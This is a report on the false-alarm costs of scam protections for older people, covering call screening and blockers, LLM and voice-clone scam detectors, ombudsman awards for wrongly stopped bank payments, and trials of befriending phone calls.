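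Blocking calls from withheld numbers is a particular problem for health services. Many genuine callers hide their numbers, including health services, government agencies and banks, according to the Scottish Government's *Effectiveness of actions to reduce harm from nuisance calls in Scotland*, a study it commissioned in about 2018. A hospital may do so to stop other people in the house learning about an appointment. Phones and networks that reject anonymous calls will reject these genuine calls too. One blind participant in Sharevski's study assumed that a call from a "blocked number" was the doctor.

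Call screening is less drastic than silencing. As Google described it in March 2025, its Call Screen feature answers the call with an automated voice and shows the owner a live transcript to help them decide whether to pick up. Owners can choose which calls to screen or turn on automatic screening, whose strictest level screens every unknown number. Apple added a similar option to the iPhone in 2025. The phone asks unsaved callers for their name and reason for calling, and rings after they respond.

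A genuine caller can fail this test in several ways. The caller has to stay on the line when a machine answers and say something that the transcript records correctly. The owner then has to read it and recognise the caller before the caller gives up. A recorded appointment reminder cannot answer questions, and a hospital clerk may be unwilling to tell a machine why she is ringing. The grandson on the borrowed phone may say "It's only me, Nan". That is enough if his grandmother hears his voice, but it is much less convincing as text because a scammer would say the same.

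Some callers will also hang up because they distrust the machine. In Sharevski's study, 30 of the 72 participants treated a recorded or artificial voice as a sign of a scam, and six said they hung up as soon as they heard one. They were describing calls they received, but an elderly friend calling from a new number might react the same way to an artificial voice asking who she is.

Google reports that Pixel owners were more satisfied with their scam-call protection than iPhone or Samsung owners. Satisfaction is a poor measure of false alarms, because owners rarely hear from callers who gave up. Google's paper doesn't give the share of genuine callers who get through Call Screen. The Scottish Government's researchers looked at the wider group of systems that ask callers to do something, such as say a name or press a key. They roughly estimated that these systems were more likely to stop wanted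 calls than to let unwanted ones through, although some blocked over 90% of unwanted calls.

A fairer test would use real callers. Receptionists, relatives and older friends could ring phones from numbers the owners had not saved, with screening on for half of the calls, and researchers could count how many callers reached the person they wanted. Including some callers with strong accents or speech difficulties would show whether the transcript fails them more often.

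Silencing and screening usually let saved contacts through, so criminals can get past them by displaying a relative's number. Android's check for spoofed contacts is meant to prevent this. The phone needs some evidence beyond the displayed number that the call comes from the real contact, and a genuine call may lack it. For example, a grandson may be abroad on a network that adds no signature, or using an office phone system that displays his mobile number.

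A mistake here affects the callers the owner most wants to hear from. It can also confuse the owner. Sharevski and colleagues describe earlier research in which blind people could not understand why a number they recognised carried a scam warning. Anyone relying on such a check should ask Google what share of genuine contacts' calls the check flags, with separate figures for calls from abroad and calls through office systems.

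### Call blockers in vulnerable people's homes

British trading standards teams, which enforce consumer law locally, have been fitting call blockers in older and vulnerable people's homes for over a decade. The usual device, trueCall, sits between a landline phone and its socket. Calls from trusted numbers ring as normal, calls from blocked numbers do not, and the device screens all other calls. Standard units prompt these callers to say their names, according to the Scottish Government. Units for vulnerable people prompt them to press a key, enter a code or contact someone else, such as a relative or carer.

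The stricter test is also harder for genuine callers to pass. A grandson calling from a borrowed phone can press a key, but he may not remember a code. A hospital clerk won't have a code and may not know whom else to contact. In the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *trueCall*, the seller describes a setting for people with dementia that offers "100% protection". The only sure way to achieve this is to block everyone who is not on a list of trusted callers, including genuine callers. That may be the right choice for someone with dementia whose family keeps the list up to date, but families should know that some genuine calls won't get through.

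National Trading Standards, which coordinates call-blocking trials across England and Wales, gave out about 1,500 call blockers between May 2017 and April 2018, and they blocked 108,918 calls. According to its *Successful project blocks over 100,000 nuisance calls*, the share of users worried by unwanted calls fell from 79% to 17%. East Renfrewshire Council's *Call blockers and video doorbell systems protect East Renfrewshire residents from scams* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 units blocked over a million calls in 13 years.

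National Trading Standards' *Call Blocking* (2021) has the fullest figures, covering 1,084 units installed by April 2020. The units received 283,700 calls, of which 184,506 came from "invited" callers and 99,194 were scam or nuisance calls. They blocked 98,701 of the scam or nuisance calls, or more than 99%.

These categories do not include false alarms. An invited caller is someone the user knows, is expecting to hear from or has put on the trusted list, and every other call counts as a scam or a nuisance. If a new consultant's secretary rang unexpectedly and hung up when the machine answered, the call would most likely have been counted as a nuisance call successfully blocked. This is the same mistake as counting every cancelled payment as a scam, and it makes the 99% figure unreliable. For its cost-benefit calculation, National Trading Standards used a lower success rate of 91% for scam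 calls, which trueCall had estimated by checking its database against independent lists of scam numbers.

National Trading Standards published no false-positive rate for the trial. The table shows what the rate would have been if some of the 98,701 blocked calls were genuine.

| Share of blocked calls that were genuine | Genuine calls lost | Lost per home | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
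| 1% | 987 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,935 | 4.6 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9,870 | 9.1 | 5.1% |

Even in the last row, nine out of ten blocks are correct. Whether losing nine genuine calls per home would be serious depends on who was calling. Trial staff could have checked this with little extra work by tracing a random sample of blocked numbers. They were already analysing the call data to find criminals, and identified 147 separate operations, so they had much of the information needed to look for surgeries and pharmacies too.

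Before installation, 228 applicants said they had lost money to scam or nuisance calls. Three months after installation, staff surveyed 529 users, and none reported a loss since getting the device. National Trading Standards calculated that the project saved £32 for every £1 it cost, but the calculation assigns no cost to genuine calls that did not get through.

Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being*, studied the same project using a seven-question wellbeing scale. Among the 181 people who completed it both before installation and three months later, the average score rose from 21 to 26, just above the national average of about 25. People who considered themselves vulnerable gained more than the others. The average score for feeling close to other people also rose, from 3.4 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, which is some evidence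 that the devices had not isolated users.

That evidence is weak. Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke had no comparison group and say they cannot infer cause and effect. The participants had applied for a blocker because nuisance calls bothered them, and only 181 of the 770 who agreed to take part completed both surveys. The second survey was by phone, so anyone whose blocker stopped too many calls was harder to reach, unless the interviewers' number was on the trusted list. The interviewers also worked for the team that had supplied the free device, which may have made participants reluctant to criticise it.

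The study's recommendation of blockers for all regular landline users goes further than its evidence. Nuisance calls are very unevenly spread, according to surveys from 2013 to 2017 by the British communications regulator, Ofcom, which the Scottish Government's researchers combined. Almost half of landline users received four or fewer in four weeks, with an average of 1.5, while the worst-affected group, under 2% of users, averaged 46. If a blocker lost one genuine call every four weeks, someone in the first group would avoid only one or two nuisance calls in exchange, while someone in the worst-affected group would avoid 46. The National Trading Standards applicants averaged 23 a month, so the device made much more sense for them than it would for most people.

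### A field test of spoken warnings

Sharevski and colleagues also tested a gentler response, a spoken warning that lets the person continue. They recruited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted American adults for an interview about "unsolicited online communication", and called each of them the day before with a recorded scam message. Half of each group heard an offer of a lower interest rate, and the other half a threat of legal action over their Social Security number. Both messages told them to press one.

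A third of the participants heard no warning. Another third first heard a short warning that the call was likely a scam and that they should hang up or proceed with caution. The rest heard a longer version that added a reason, such as that banks never rush customers into changing their accounts. With two groups, two scams and three conditions, each combination had only six people. The table gives totals from the study's call records.

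| Warning | People called | Declined or went to voicemail | Answered and hung up | Answered and pressed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Short | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| With a reason | 24 | 14 | 8 | 2 |

Both people who pressed 1 were legally blind and had heard the longer warning. One did so by accident while using a screen reader. The other wanted to waste the scammer's time so that he couldn't use it on "some poor little old lady down the street".

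The results cannot support Sharevski and colleagues' conclusion that the warnings work, because nobody who heard the scam pressed 1, with or without a warning. Participants said that the warnings helped them decide to hang up, and most liked them, though sighted people generally preferred to see a warning on the screen. Only eight of the 72 participants were aged 60 or over, so the study provides little evidence about older people.

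It also provides no false-positive rate, because every call was a mock scam. Of the 19 people who answered and heard a warning, 17 hung up. If people responded the same way to warnings on a hospital's calls, most of those calls would fail. But these participants had good reason to hang up, and they might have behaved differently with a caller they were expecting.

The longer warning could make a false alarm more convincing. Its Social Security version told people that government agencies never discuss legal matters or ask about Social Security numbers over the phone. But real Social Security staff sometimes call people about cases in progress, and someone who had just heard that warning might well hang up on them. To measure this, researchers could play the same warnings before calls that participants wanted, such as a reminder from their own clinic, and count how many participants stayed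 on the line.

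## Testing assistants that read messages or listen to calls

Message checkers, chat assistants and live scam detectors assess the conversation itself, unlike call labels and call screening. In one way they are easier to test than a bank's filter, because testers can collect or write conversations whose outcome they already know. But the results depend heavily on which genuine conversations the testers choose. A tool that never flags a chat about football as fraud may still flag a genuine request for help from a grandson in trouble.

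### How a language model reaches a verdict

Many of the newer tools use a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text. The developer has the model label the conversation so far, for example as "fraud" or "safe". Each new message can change the label, because the model bases it on the whole conversation. For example, a request for money is more suspicious from a stranger who has spent a month complimenting the user than from a plumber who has just fixed a tap.

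A genuine plea for money from a grandson can be urgent and secretive, and can show other signs of a scam. Suppose he has to pay a letting agent £600 by five o'clock, but drops his phone in a canal and texts from a friend's. His banking app was on the lost phone, so he asks his grandmother to pay the friend. His message therefore comes from a new number and asks for a payment to a third party. Criminals use this script because real emergencies produce the same messages.

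If a criminal and a genuine sender wrote exactly the same texts, no model could tell them apart from the words alone. If 90 of every 100 such exchanges came from criminals, a tool that always warned would be wrong for ten families, and a tool that never warned would miss 90 scams. Evidence from outside the messages, such as a call to the letting agent, can remove this error, but a better model cannot.

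### A benchmark of 278 conversations

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that follows a conversation as it grows. It has seven components. One looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses in each message from the other person. If it finds any, three more extract them, check whether they belong to the organisation the sender claims to represent, and judge that message on its own.

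A fifth component, the investigator, first runs after three messages. It summarizes the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level. It then runs every five messages if the threat level is "none" and every two if it is high. The sixth uses the summary and recent messages to decide whether the conversation is turning into a scam, and the last writes advice for the user in plain language.

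The researchers tested the system on 150 genuine conversations and 128 scams of eight types. Of the scams, 110 were real cases from public sources, and a language model generated the other 18. The system caught 126 scams and wrongly flagged four genuine conversations, giving an accuracy of 97.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.7% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 6.7%).

Precision was 96.9% in a test where nearly half the conversations were scams. If one in 100 were a scam, the same error rates would produce about 264 false alarms for every 98 scams caught, lowering precision to 27%.

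The 2.7% also averages two different kinds of conversation. Of the 150 genuine conversations, 135 came from public collections of ordinary dialogue, such as small talk and travel bookings. The researchers wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. All four false alarms were wrong-number conversations in which the stranger kept talking, and the paper's error analysis places them in the scam-like group. If that is right, the system flagged none of the 135 ordinary conversations and four of the 15 scam-like ones (27%), so a different mix would have changed the overall rate.

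### Harmless conversations that open like scams

Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 more harmless conversations that all open the way a scam might. The system flagged five of them, or 6.6%, with an interval of 2.8% to 14.5%. That is about two and a half times the rate in the main benchmark.

| How the conversation opens | Conversations | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10 | 2 |
| Family emergency | 9 | 1 |
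| Investments or cryptocurrency | 9 | 1 |
| Gift-card purchase | 10 | 1 |
| Job recruiter | 9 | 0 |
| Bank fraud alert | 10 | 0 |
| Marketplace sale | 10 | 0 |
| Customer support | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 5 |

One of the five was a relative who really did need money. The categories are too small to rank by error rate. One error in nine family emergencies is compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 44%, and the absence of errors in bank alerts is compatible with a rate of 28%.

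Someone who has ten such conversations a month would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm each month, if the errors are independent. The ends of the interval give chances of 25% and 79%. But the errors may well not be independent, because a system that misreads the way one grandson writes will probably misread him again. Some households could therefore get repeated false alarms while others get none.

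The evidence doesn't support Adnan and colleagues' claim that 6.6% is a realistic upper bound for the false alarm rate in real use. The upper end of their own interval is more than twice as high. They also wrote every conversation to end harmlessly, whereas a real one may break off early, for example when a grandson's phone battery dies.

The 76 conversations contain no phone numbers, links or email addresses, so the component that checks contact details had nothing to check. In the main benchmark, removing that component raised the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 6.7%. In real use, the component could confirm that a bank alert is genuine, or make a small charity look suspicious because its number is hard to find online.

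The main benchmark also has no long genuine conversations; the longest is 32 messages. The researchers did test the system on 83 real romance scams, which typically ran to hundreds of messages, and it caught them all. But an honest new friendship can last just as long. Even on its slowest schedule, the system would judge a 300-message friendship about 60 times, and each check could raise a false alarm.

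Waiting until a conversation ends helps the system avoid flagging genuine ones, but by then a victim may have paid. When the same language model read each complete benchmark conversation once, it wrongly flagged only two of the 150 genuine ones. Another single-prompt version flagged ten, including conversations about family emergencies and bank alerts. That version presumably judged conversations while they were still going on, because the paper reports when it raised each alarm.

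The system looks better when compared with unaided people. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations. Participants recognised 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the genuine conversations, with "not sure" counted as a wrong answer. People this suspicious might make fewer mistakes with a good assistant, although the 12 conversations were a different test from the 278.

None of those 100 people was 65 or older. In a second study, two of the 45 people who used the system were 65 or older. The 45 participants chose what the researchers considered a safe action after 86.7% of scam warnings. That figure doesn't separate correct warnings from false ones, and ignoring a relative's real request because of a false warning is not safe for the relative.

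### Asking an assistant about a single message

A chat assistant usually sees less than Adnan's system does. The user pastes in one message, perhaps without the sender's number or the earlier conversation. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, found that ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages when it worked alone. When they supplied similar examples from a labelled collection of scam messages, that rate fell to 3.5% and the share of missed scams fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. The experiment was preliminary and its scam messages were synthetic, but it suggests that the material a model is given can greatly affect its accuracy.

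False positive rates also vary between models. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini flagged 351 of 1,426 non-scam messages (25%) as scams. Another commercial model flagged 38 of the same messages, and two further models flagged four each. Test results for one assistant are therefore a poor guide to another, or to the same assistant after an update.

Tests on ordinary chat are likely to understate false positives. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and several open models could tell if a text looked like a scam, and took its harmless examples from a collection of over 230,000 ordinary chat texts. The genuine messages people ask an assistant about are ones that worry them, such as a hospital's request for a date of birth or a text from an unknown number that begins "Hi Nan". The false-positive rate for this use should be measured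 on messages like these.

### Warnings during a live call

A detector that listens to a call has to decide before the call ends. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. After each speaker's turn, the model had to answer "fraud" or "safe". The models caught 98% to 100% of the scams. On synthetic calls, however, four of the five had a precision of 0.70 to 0.77, meaning that 23% to 30% of their "fraud" answers were wrong.

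The accuracy figures imply that the synthetic set had about as many normal calls as scams, so those four models wrongly flagged roughly 30% to 40% of the normal ones. The set was deliberately hard, with normal calls built around suspicious words. Precision was 0.94 or higher on transcripts of real calls from video sites, but those calls may have been unusually easy, since people tend to post the most blatant scams.

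In one false alarm, an airline agent was helping a customer rebook a flight. The detector flagged the call at the 15th turn, when the agent mentioned paying the change fee. Checking a call more often makes such mistakes more likely. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error at each turn, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of legitimate 28-turn calls.

Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait. GLM4's precision rose from 0.70 to 0.83, cutting its false-positive rate from about 40% to about 20%. It caught 98% of the synthetic scams instead of all of them. ERNIE's precision rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but it caught only 94% of the scams. The rebooked flight was now correctly judged safe at the end of the call. Waiting also delayed correct warnings. In a call from a fake police officer, the alert moved from the sixth turn to the tenth, when he was already asking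 for identity card details.

Some Pixel phones now offer this kind of protection. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default and runs entirely on the phone. When it detects a likely scam, it alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration, and the user can tap "Not a scam" or end the call. The help page says the feature is not 100% accurate but gives no rate for false alarms or missed scams.

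The phone keeps no audio or transcript, which protects privacy but means nobody can replay a disputed call to check whether the alert was right. Counting taps on "Not a scam" would be a poor way to measure false alarms, because a victim who trusts the caller would tap it too. Outside testers could get a better estimate by calling Pixel phones with scripts based on genuine calls and counting the alerts.

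Tests could also measure how people respond to alerts. The experiment in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared people who received AI alerts during a simulated scam call with people who received none. Participants knew beforehand that the call might be a scam or a legitimate notice from a prosecutor's office. Adding a version in which the prosecutor was real would show how many people hang up because of a false alert.

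### Detectors of cloned voices

Voice-clone detectors analyse the sound of a call for signs of a synthetic voice and ignore what the caller says. They could expose a criminal who has cloned a grandson's voice, but they could also label the grandson's real voice a fake. If one call in 10,000 from an apparent relative used a clone, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real voices would raise about 100 false alarms for each cloned call.

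A synthetic-speech detector checks the caller's voice, so one that works badly for older speakers would mainly harm an older user's friends and siblings. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on about 900,000 clips of genuine speech. Most wrongly flagged speakers in their teens and sixties more often than other speakers, but the results varied between detectors. One flagged women in their sixties about 23 percentage points more often than women in their thirties, while another flagged men in their sixties less often than any other group of men.

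Accent made a larger difference. One detector flagged South Asian women 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women. On average, the six detectors wrongly flagged 71% to 87% of genuine stuttered clips, depending on the threshold. Stuttering may not account for all of these errors, because the stuttered clips came from podcasts, while the fluent speech used for comparison came from the dataset the researchers had used to set the thresholds. One of the six detectors flagged nearly every genuine clip in the age and accent tests.

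Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. For one detector, it rose from 12.3% for speakers aged 20 to 39 to 20.3% for those over 70. They attribute the gap to the detectors being more likely to miss clones of older voices, so the study is weak evidence that real older voices cause more false alarms. It also covers only 50 speakers, all from European Parliament recordings.

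A relative calling in trouble may start calmly and then break down. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) compared speech with constant emotion to speech in which the emotion changes. On one dataset, a change of emotion raised false alarms on genuine speech by 18.6 to 24.4 points for two of seven detectors. Both already did worse than chance on that dataset, and some of the others became less likely to flag real speech when the emotion changed. This is a reason for developers to test distressed speech, but it doesn't show that detectors in general mistake distress for fakery. Chen and Koppisetti work for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection.

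Other studies found no such differences. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), Resemble AI reports that across 10,240 clips, its own detector's accuracy varied by no more than two points with the speaker's age, gender or US region. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) also found no bias by age or first language, and the few errors came from poor recordings. Newer detectors may be better than the six that Yadav and colleagues tested. But a detector can be equally accurate for two groups and still raise more false alarms for one of them, if it also catches more of the fakes in that group.

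Recording quality may matter more than the speaker's age. A detector in *AUDDT* (2025) labelled 82% of real speech as fake after software had cleaned up the sound, as phones and calling apps often do to remove background noise. Illness can also change speech enough to make detectors trained on healthy voices fail, according to *HCFD* (2026).

The person hearing the alert can't reliably tell when it is wrong. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), the 1,768 listeners identified real voices less accurately than most kinds of fake voice, so people now often doubt genuine speech. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger adults at identifying AI speech. Synthetic voices don't prove fraud, since appointment reminders use them, as do some people who have lost their own voices.

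### Building a fair test set

A fair test needs genuine conversations that a worried person might mistake for scams, and older people are the best source of these. Testers could pay a few dozen of them, including some who are recently bereaved, live alone or find technology difficult, to describe calls and messages that alarmed them or their families but turned out to be genuine. Testers and participants could then rebuild these conversations together, changing names and numbers but keeping the details that caused alarm. A researcher writing alone may not think to include a hospital clerk who refuses to say why she is calling, or a grandson who explains his situation poorly.

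The set should cover at least these kinds of conversation:

- Family emergencies, including some in which the relative uses a new number, wants the money sent to a third party or asks for secrecy.
- Calls and messages from institutions, such as a bank's fraud team, a hospital, a court or a debt collector, with realistic contact details for the tool to check.
- New friendships and romances that last for months, including some that begin with a wrong number and some in which a friend eventually asks for a loan.

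Testers should pair each genuine conversation with a scam that opens in the same way. Without the scams, a tool could score perfectly by never warning anyone. Some pairs will be impossible to tell apart from the words alone, and testers should score these separately. In these cases the tool should advise the user to check with the person through a known number, and a confident verdict either way is a mistake.

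Testers should feed in the messages one at a time and record when the first alert appears. An alert that the tool later withdraws still counts as a false alarm, because the user may already have blocked a relative. Testers should also run each conversation several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same text. For tools that listen to calls, actors or volunteers with a range of ages, accents and speech impairments should read the scripts over ordinary phone lines, with some background noise.

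The test set also has to be large enough. If a tool flagged 20 of 400 genuine conversations, the confidence interval would run from about 3% to 8%, compared with 3% to 15% for five of 76. To compare family emergencies with bank calls, testers would need several hundred of each. They should keep part of the set unpublished, because developers may train later models on published data.

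## Estimating the harm of a false alarm, from late payments to isolation

A false-positive rate counts every false alarm equally, whether the customer loses ten seconds or a house. To decide how many false alarms to accept, a bank or phone company also needs to know how much harm each one does. The evidence is better for payments than for calls, because complaints about stopped payments leave a record.

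### What ombudsmen pay for a wrongly stopped payment

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions, each with a reference number beginning with DRN. The decisions describe individual false alarms in detail but rarely give the customer's age.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4797599* (2024), Miss R was buying a house and tried to send £25,000 to her solicitor. Santander blocked the payment and released it later the same day. She said she had told the bank about the purchase beforehand. The ombudsman accepted that the alarm was false and that it had worried her, but he called her upset "unfortunate and necessary – but not unfair" and awarded her nothing.

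Mr and Mrs W, the couple in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6030904*, had much more trouble. On a Friday in February 2025, Mr W tried to pay several thousand pounds by card to an investment company he had been paying for over 30 years, and Halifax blocked his card. He and his wife, who was ill, took identification to a branch the next day, but the bank did not lift the block until Monday. It also refused several large cheques, and those payments did not go through until 10 March. The ombudsman approved £500 for the distress and inconvenience of Halifax's poor service, which included a branch appointment that staff cancelled after the couple had waited over half an hour. But he judged the fraud checks reasonable and refused to award lost interest, which Mr W put at more than £1,000.

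The customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5715729* was abroad when TSB blocked a transfer to his own overseas account. He said he once spent more than three hours trying to reach the bank by phone. TSB had him fill in a form and then insisted that he ring again, which he refused to do. The ombudsman awarded £200 because this demand was unreasonable, but she refused to cover any wider losses because the block was fair.

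Other Financial Ombudsman Service decisions follow the same principle. In *DRN 3692154*, an investigator proposed £75 because the bank had handled the last stage of lifting a block badly. In *DRN 6011625*, a customer said that a branch manager had humiliated him in public and made him leave by a back door, and Bank of Scotland raised its payment from £70 to £200. The ombudsman in *DRN 4803241* refused to compensate a Co-op customer for the decision to block her account and considered only how the bank had dealt with her afterwards. In another case, where an account block also cut the customer off from money the bank did not suspect, the service called £300 "a sizeable award".

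These sums therefore do not measure the harm of a false alarm. An ombudsman compensates customers for a bank's mistakes, and a reasonable false alarm does not count as one, though it causes the customer the same trouble as an unreasonable one. The Halifax decision also notes that the couple might have had a claim for the lost money if the bank had unreasonably failed to stop a scam. A bank that considers only what it might have to pay will count a missed scam at up to its full value and a reasonable false alarm at nothing.

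The awards are still useful as a rough scale for distress, from nothing for a worrying afternoon to £500 for about ten days of trouble. The cases involve people who complained to the bank and then to the ombudsman, so they are probably worse than most false alarms. They also leave out people too ill or confused to complain.

Lost time is a more common harm and easier to price. A customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5568686* said he had spent six hours trying to make a legitimate investment payment that Halifax had blocked. At £13 an hour, close to the British minimum wage, those six hours are worth £78. A half-hour call to release a payment would cost £6.50. Retired people's time is worth no less, and a call that takes a confident customer half an hour may take someone who is deaf or confused much longer.

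Short delays can add up to a large cost. A cost of £17 per false alarm might be enough to cancel the net benefit of the British refund rule, and that equals about 80 minutes of a customer's time at £13 an hour.

### Missed deadlines, charges and relatives left waiting

Lost interest is usually trivial. At 4% a year, the grandmother's £3,000 would earn about 33p a day, and even £500,000 would earn about £55. Delays become expensive when the payment has a deadline or a price changes in the meantime.

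Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer who wanted to transfer NZ$500,000 to buy gold. His bank refused because it suspected a scam, and he later said the exchange rate had moved and the gold had cost him more. The ombudsman scheme did not uphold his complaint about the delay, but he accepted NZ$1,500 from the bank for how it had explained the delay. The article doesn't include the size of his loss.

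Critics of Singapore's 24-hour holds raised similar worries before the rule took effect in October 2025. Fintech News Singapore reported fears that buyers who pay on the last day of an option to purchase a property would lose both the property and the option fee. Investors expected to miss opportunities, and businesses worried about paying suppliers and staff late. These were predictions, mostly from online forums. However, one business owner said the bank had already held one of his transfers for a full day, although he had made more than 200 identical transfers to the same company account.

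A false alarm may harm the recipient of a payment more than the bank's customer. If the 78-year-old's payment arrives a day late, she loses a day's interest, but her grandson may lose a flat, have to borrow at short notice, or have to ask a landlord to trust that the money is coming. No published figures cover relatives in his position. Banks could collect some by asking, in the calls they already make about held payments, what would happen if the money arrived tomorrow instead of today.

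Rare losses, such as a forfeited deposit, can outweigh common inconveniences. If one false alarm in 200 cost somebody a £3,000 deposit, these cases alone would add £15 to the average cost of a false alarm, which is more than the cost of two half-hour phone calls. Nobody knows whether the true rate is one in 200 or one in 20,000, so a bank should test its threshold against both.

There is also little evidence on charges. In a case at CIFO, the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman, HSBC held a payment for two days for fraud checks. The recipient's bank rejected it three weeks later, and the customer got his money back minus US$75. HSBC offered him US$200 for charges, interest and distress. The charge followed the rejection, so the fraud check may not have caused it. TSB offered to refund the cost of its customer's international calls if he sent evidence, which is sensible but makes more work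 for someone who has already lost time.

### Losing the only way to bank

Blocking an account does more harm than stopping one payment, because the customer may lose access to money for food and bills. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5811417*, Barclays could not reach a customer about a £10,000 transfer, so it cancelled the payment and blocked his account. He rang three days later, and Barclays said it lifted the block immediately. How long a block lasts can therefore depend on how quickly the customer notices it and reaches the bank.

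A block may be hard to lift for someone like the scam victim in the Frontier Economics evaluation, a woman who could barely move around and relied on online banking. Halifax told Mr W he could prove his identity by uploading a document through a link on his mobile phone or by visiting a branch. Someone who is housebound and has no smartphone could do neither without help. TSB's customer said he could have resolved matters much sooner through the bank's mobile chat, which the block had made unavailable.

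The consumer organisation that described the woman told Frontier that freezes and delays cause indirect financial and emotional harm, particularly for vulnerable customers. Her case is one example from an organisation that supports victims, and it does not show how many people are in her position. Frontier does not say how long she was without access or what it cost her.

Any estimate of this harm in pounds is an extrapolation. The £200 from TSB is a reasonable minimum, since that customer could still use a phone and travel. For the maximum, CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision* describes a couple whose transfer for a property purchase was late. HSBC offered them £1,200 for distress and inconvenience, and they wanted £2,000. The delay may have had nothing to do with fraud checks, but HSBC's offer shows what one bank thought a stressful delay was worth. A housebound person who has to ask a neighbour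 for food money might reasonably want more.

### Calls that never arrive

Many Americans in Google's survey had missed an important call because it was wrongly labelled as spam, but Google did not report how this affected them. A hospital that can't get through will often ring again or write, so the patient loses a few days and has to rearrange an appointment. But if the hospital was calling to offer a cancelled slot that afternoon, or to ask the patient to come in because of a test result, missing the call could do serious harm. Nobody seems to have counted how often either happens. A hospital could find out by checking the records of patients it failed to reach by phone.

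There is also very little direct evidence on whether filters reduce contact with friends and relatives. The closest is the British call-blocker study, which measured users' wellbeing but did not count calls from people they knew. A better study would count calls from friends and relatives before and after people turn on a filter.

Filters may also discourage new friendships. All four false alarms in Adnan and colleagues' main test of a scam detector involved a stranger who had dialled a wrong number and kept talking. Most such callers may well be scammers, so a warning is often sensible. But for someone whose friends have died, a system that treats every new acquaintance as a threat removes one of the few ways to make new friends. No study has followed people after a filter interrupted a new friendship.

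Repeated warnings might also lead a person to stop answering the phone altogether. Google's figures for Pixel owners suggest that spam labels affect how people respond to individual calls, but they don't show this broader effect, and no study seems to have tested for it over months.

### Trials of friendly phone calls

With so little direct evidence, the best guide to the value of contact comes from trials in which researchers arranged phone calls for isolated people. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, recruited 240 clients of a Texas meal-delivery charity in summer 2020, during the pandemic. The clients' average age was 69, and more than half lived alone. A randomly chosen half received calls for four weeks from 16 young people, mostly students, with about two hours' training in listening and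 running the calls. The callers rang on five days in the first week, then two to five times a week, as each client preferred. The other half received no calls.

On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the average score fell from 6.5 to 5.2 in the group that received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 in the group that did not. The effect size was 0.48, meaning the gap between the groups was about half the typical spread in scores. The effects on depression (0.31) and anxiety (0.35) were smaller. The share of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% in the group that received calls and did not fall in the other group.

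Because Kahlon and colleagues assigned people at random, the calls probably caused most of the improvement. But participants knew whether they were getting calls and may have wanted to give the friendly students a good report. A second loneliness scale showed a smaller effect (0.17) that could be due to chance. Calls may also have mattered more than usual in the summer of 2020.

These helpful calls came from strangers, through a call-centre service. A phone that silenced unsaved numbers would have sent them to voicemail. A scam detector might have flagged them too, since some romance scams also begin with a young stranger who rings every day and takes a warm interest in an older person's life. Before the trial, 510 of the charity's clients had agreed to let the researchers contact them, yet the researchers reached only 296. Kahlon and colleagues don't say why, but some of the others may have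 been ignoring unknown numbers.

Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, tested a longer programme with 119 older people in south-eastern Spain. Nursing students rang half of them weekly for nine months, for about 30 minutes each time. Three months after the calls ended, the people who had been called had improved by 5.0 points on a loneliness scale with a 30-point range, compared with 0.7 points for those who received no calls. The depression scores of the people called also improved.

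That result is probably too favourable. The group that received calls was lonelier to begin with, so it had more room to improve. It also lost 23 of its 65 members, while the comparison group lost 11 of 54. The rules allowed the researchers to remove people who did not answer the volunteers' calls. The people who remained may have been those who enjoyed the calls most.

*Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest trial, in which volunteers in Hong Kong rang 1,151 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in poverty. Some volunteers chatted about the weather or the news, while others taught mindfulness or helped people plan enjoyable activities. After a year, people in the two structured programmes were slightly less lonely than those who had only chatted, with an effect size of 0.11 (Tang, Jiang and colleagues,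 2026, *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*). By then, 61% of participants had dropped out. Everyone was offered calls, so the trial can't show how much better an ordinary chat is than no call. That comparison is the one needed to estimate the harm of a filter that blocks calls.

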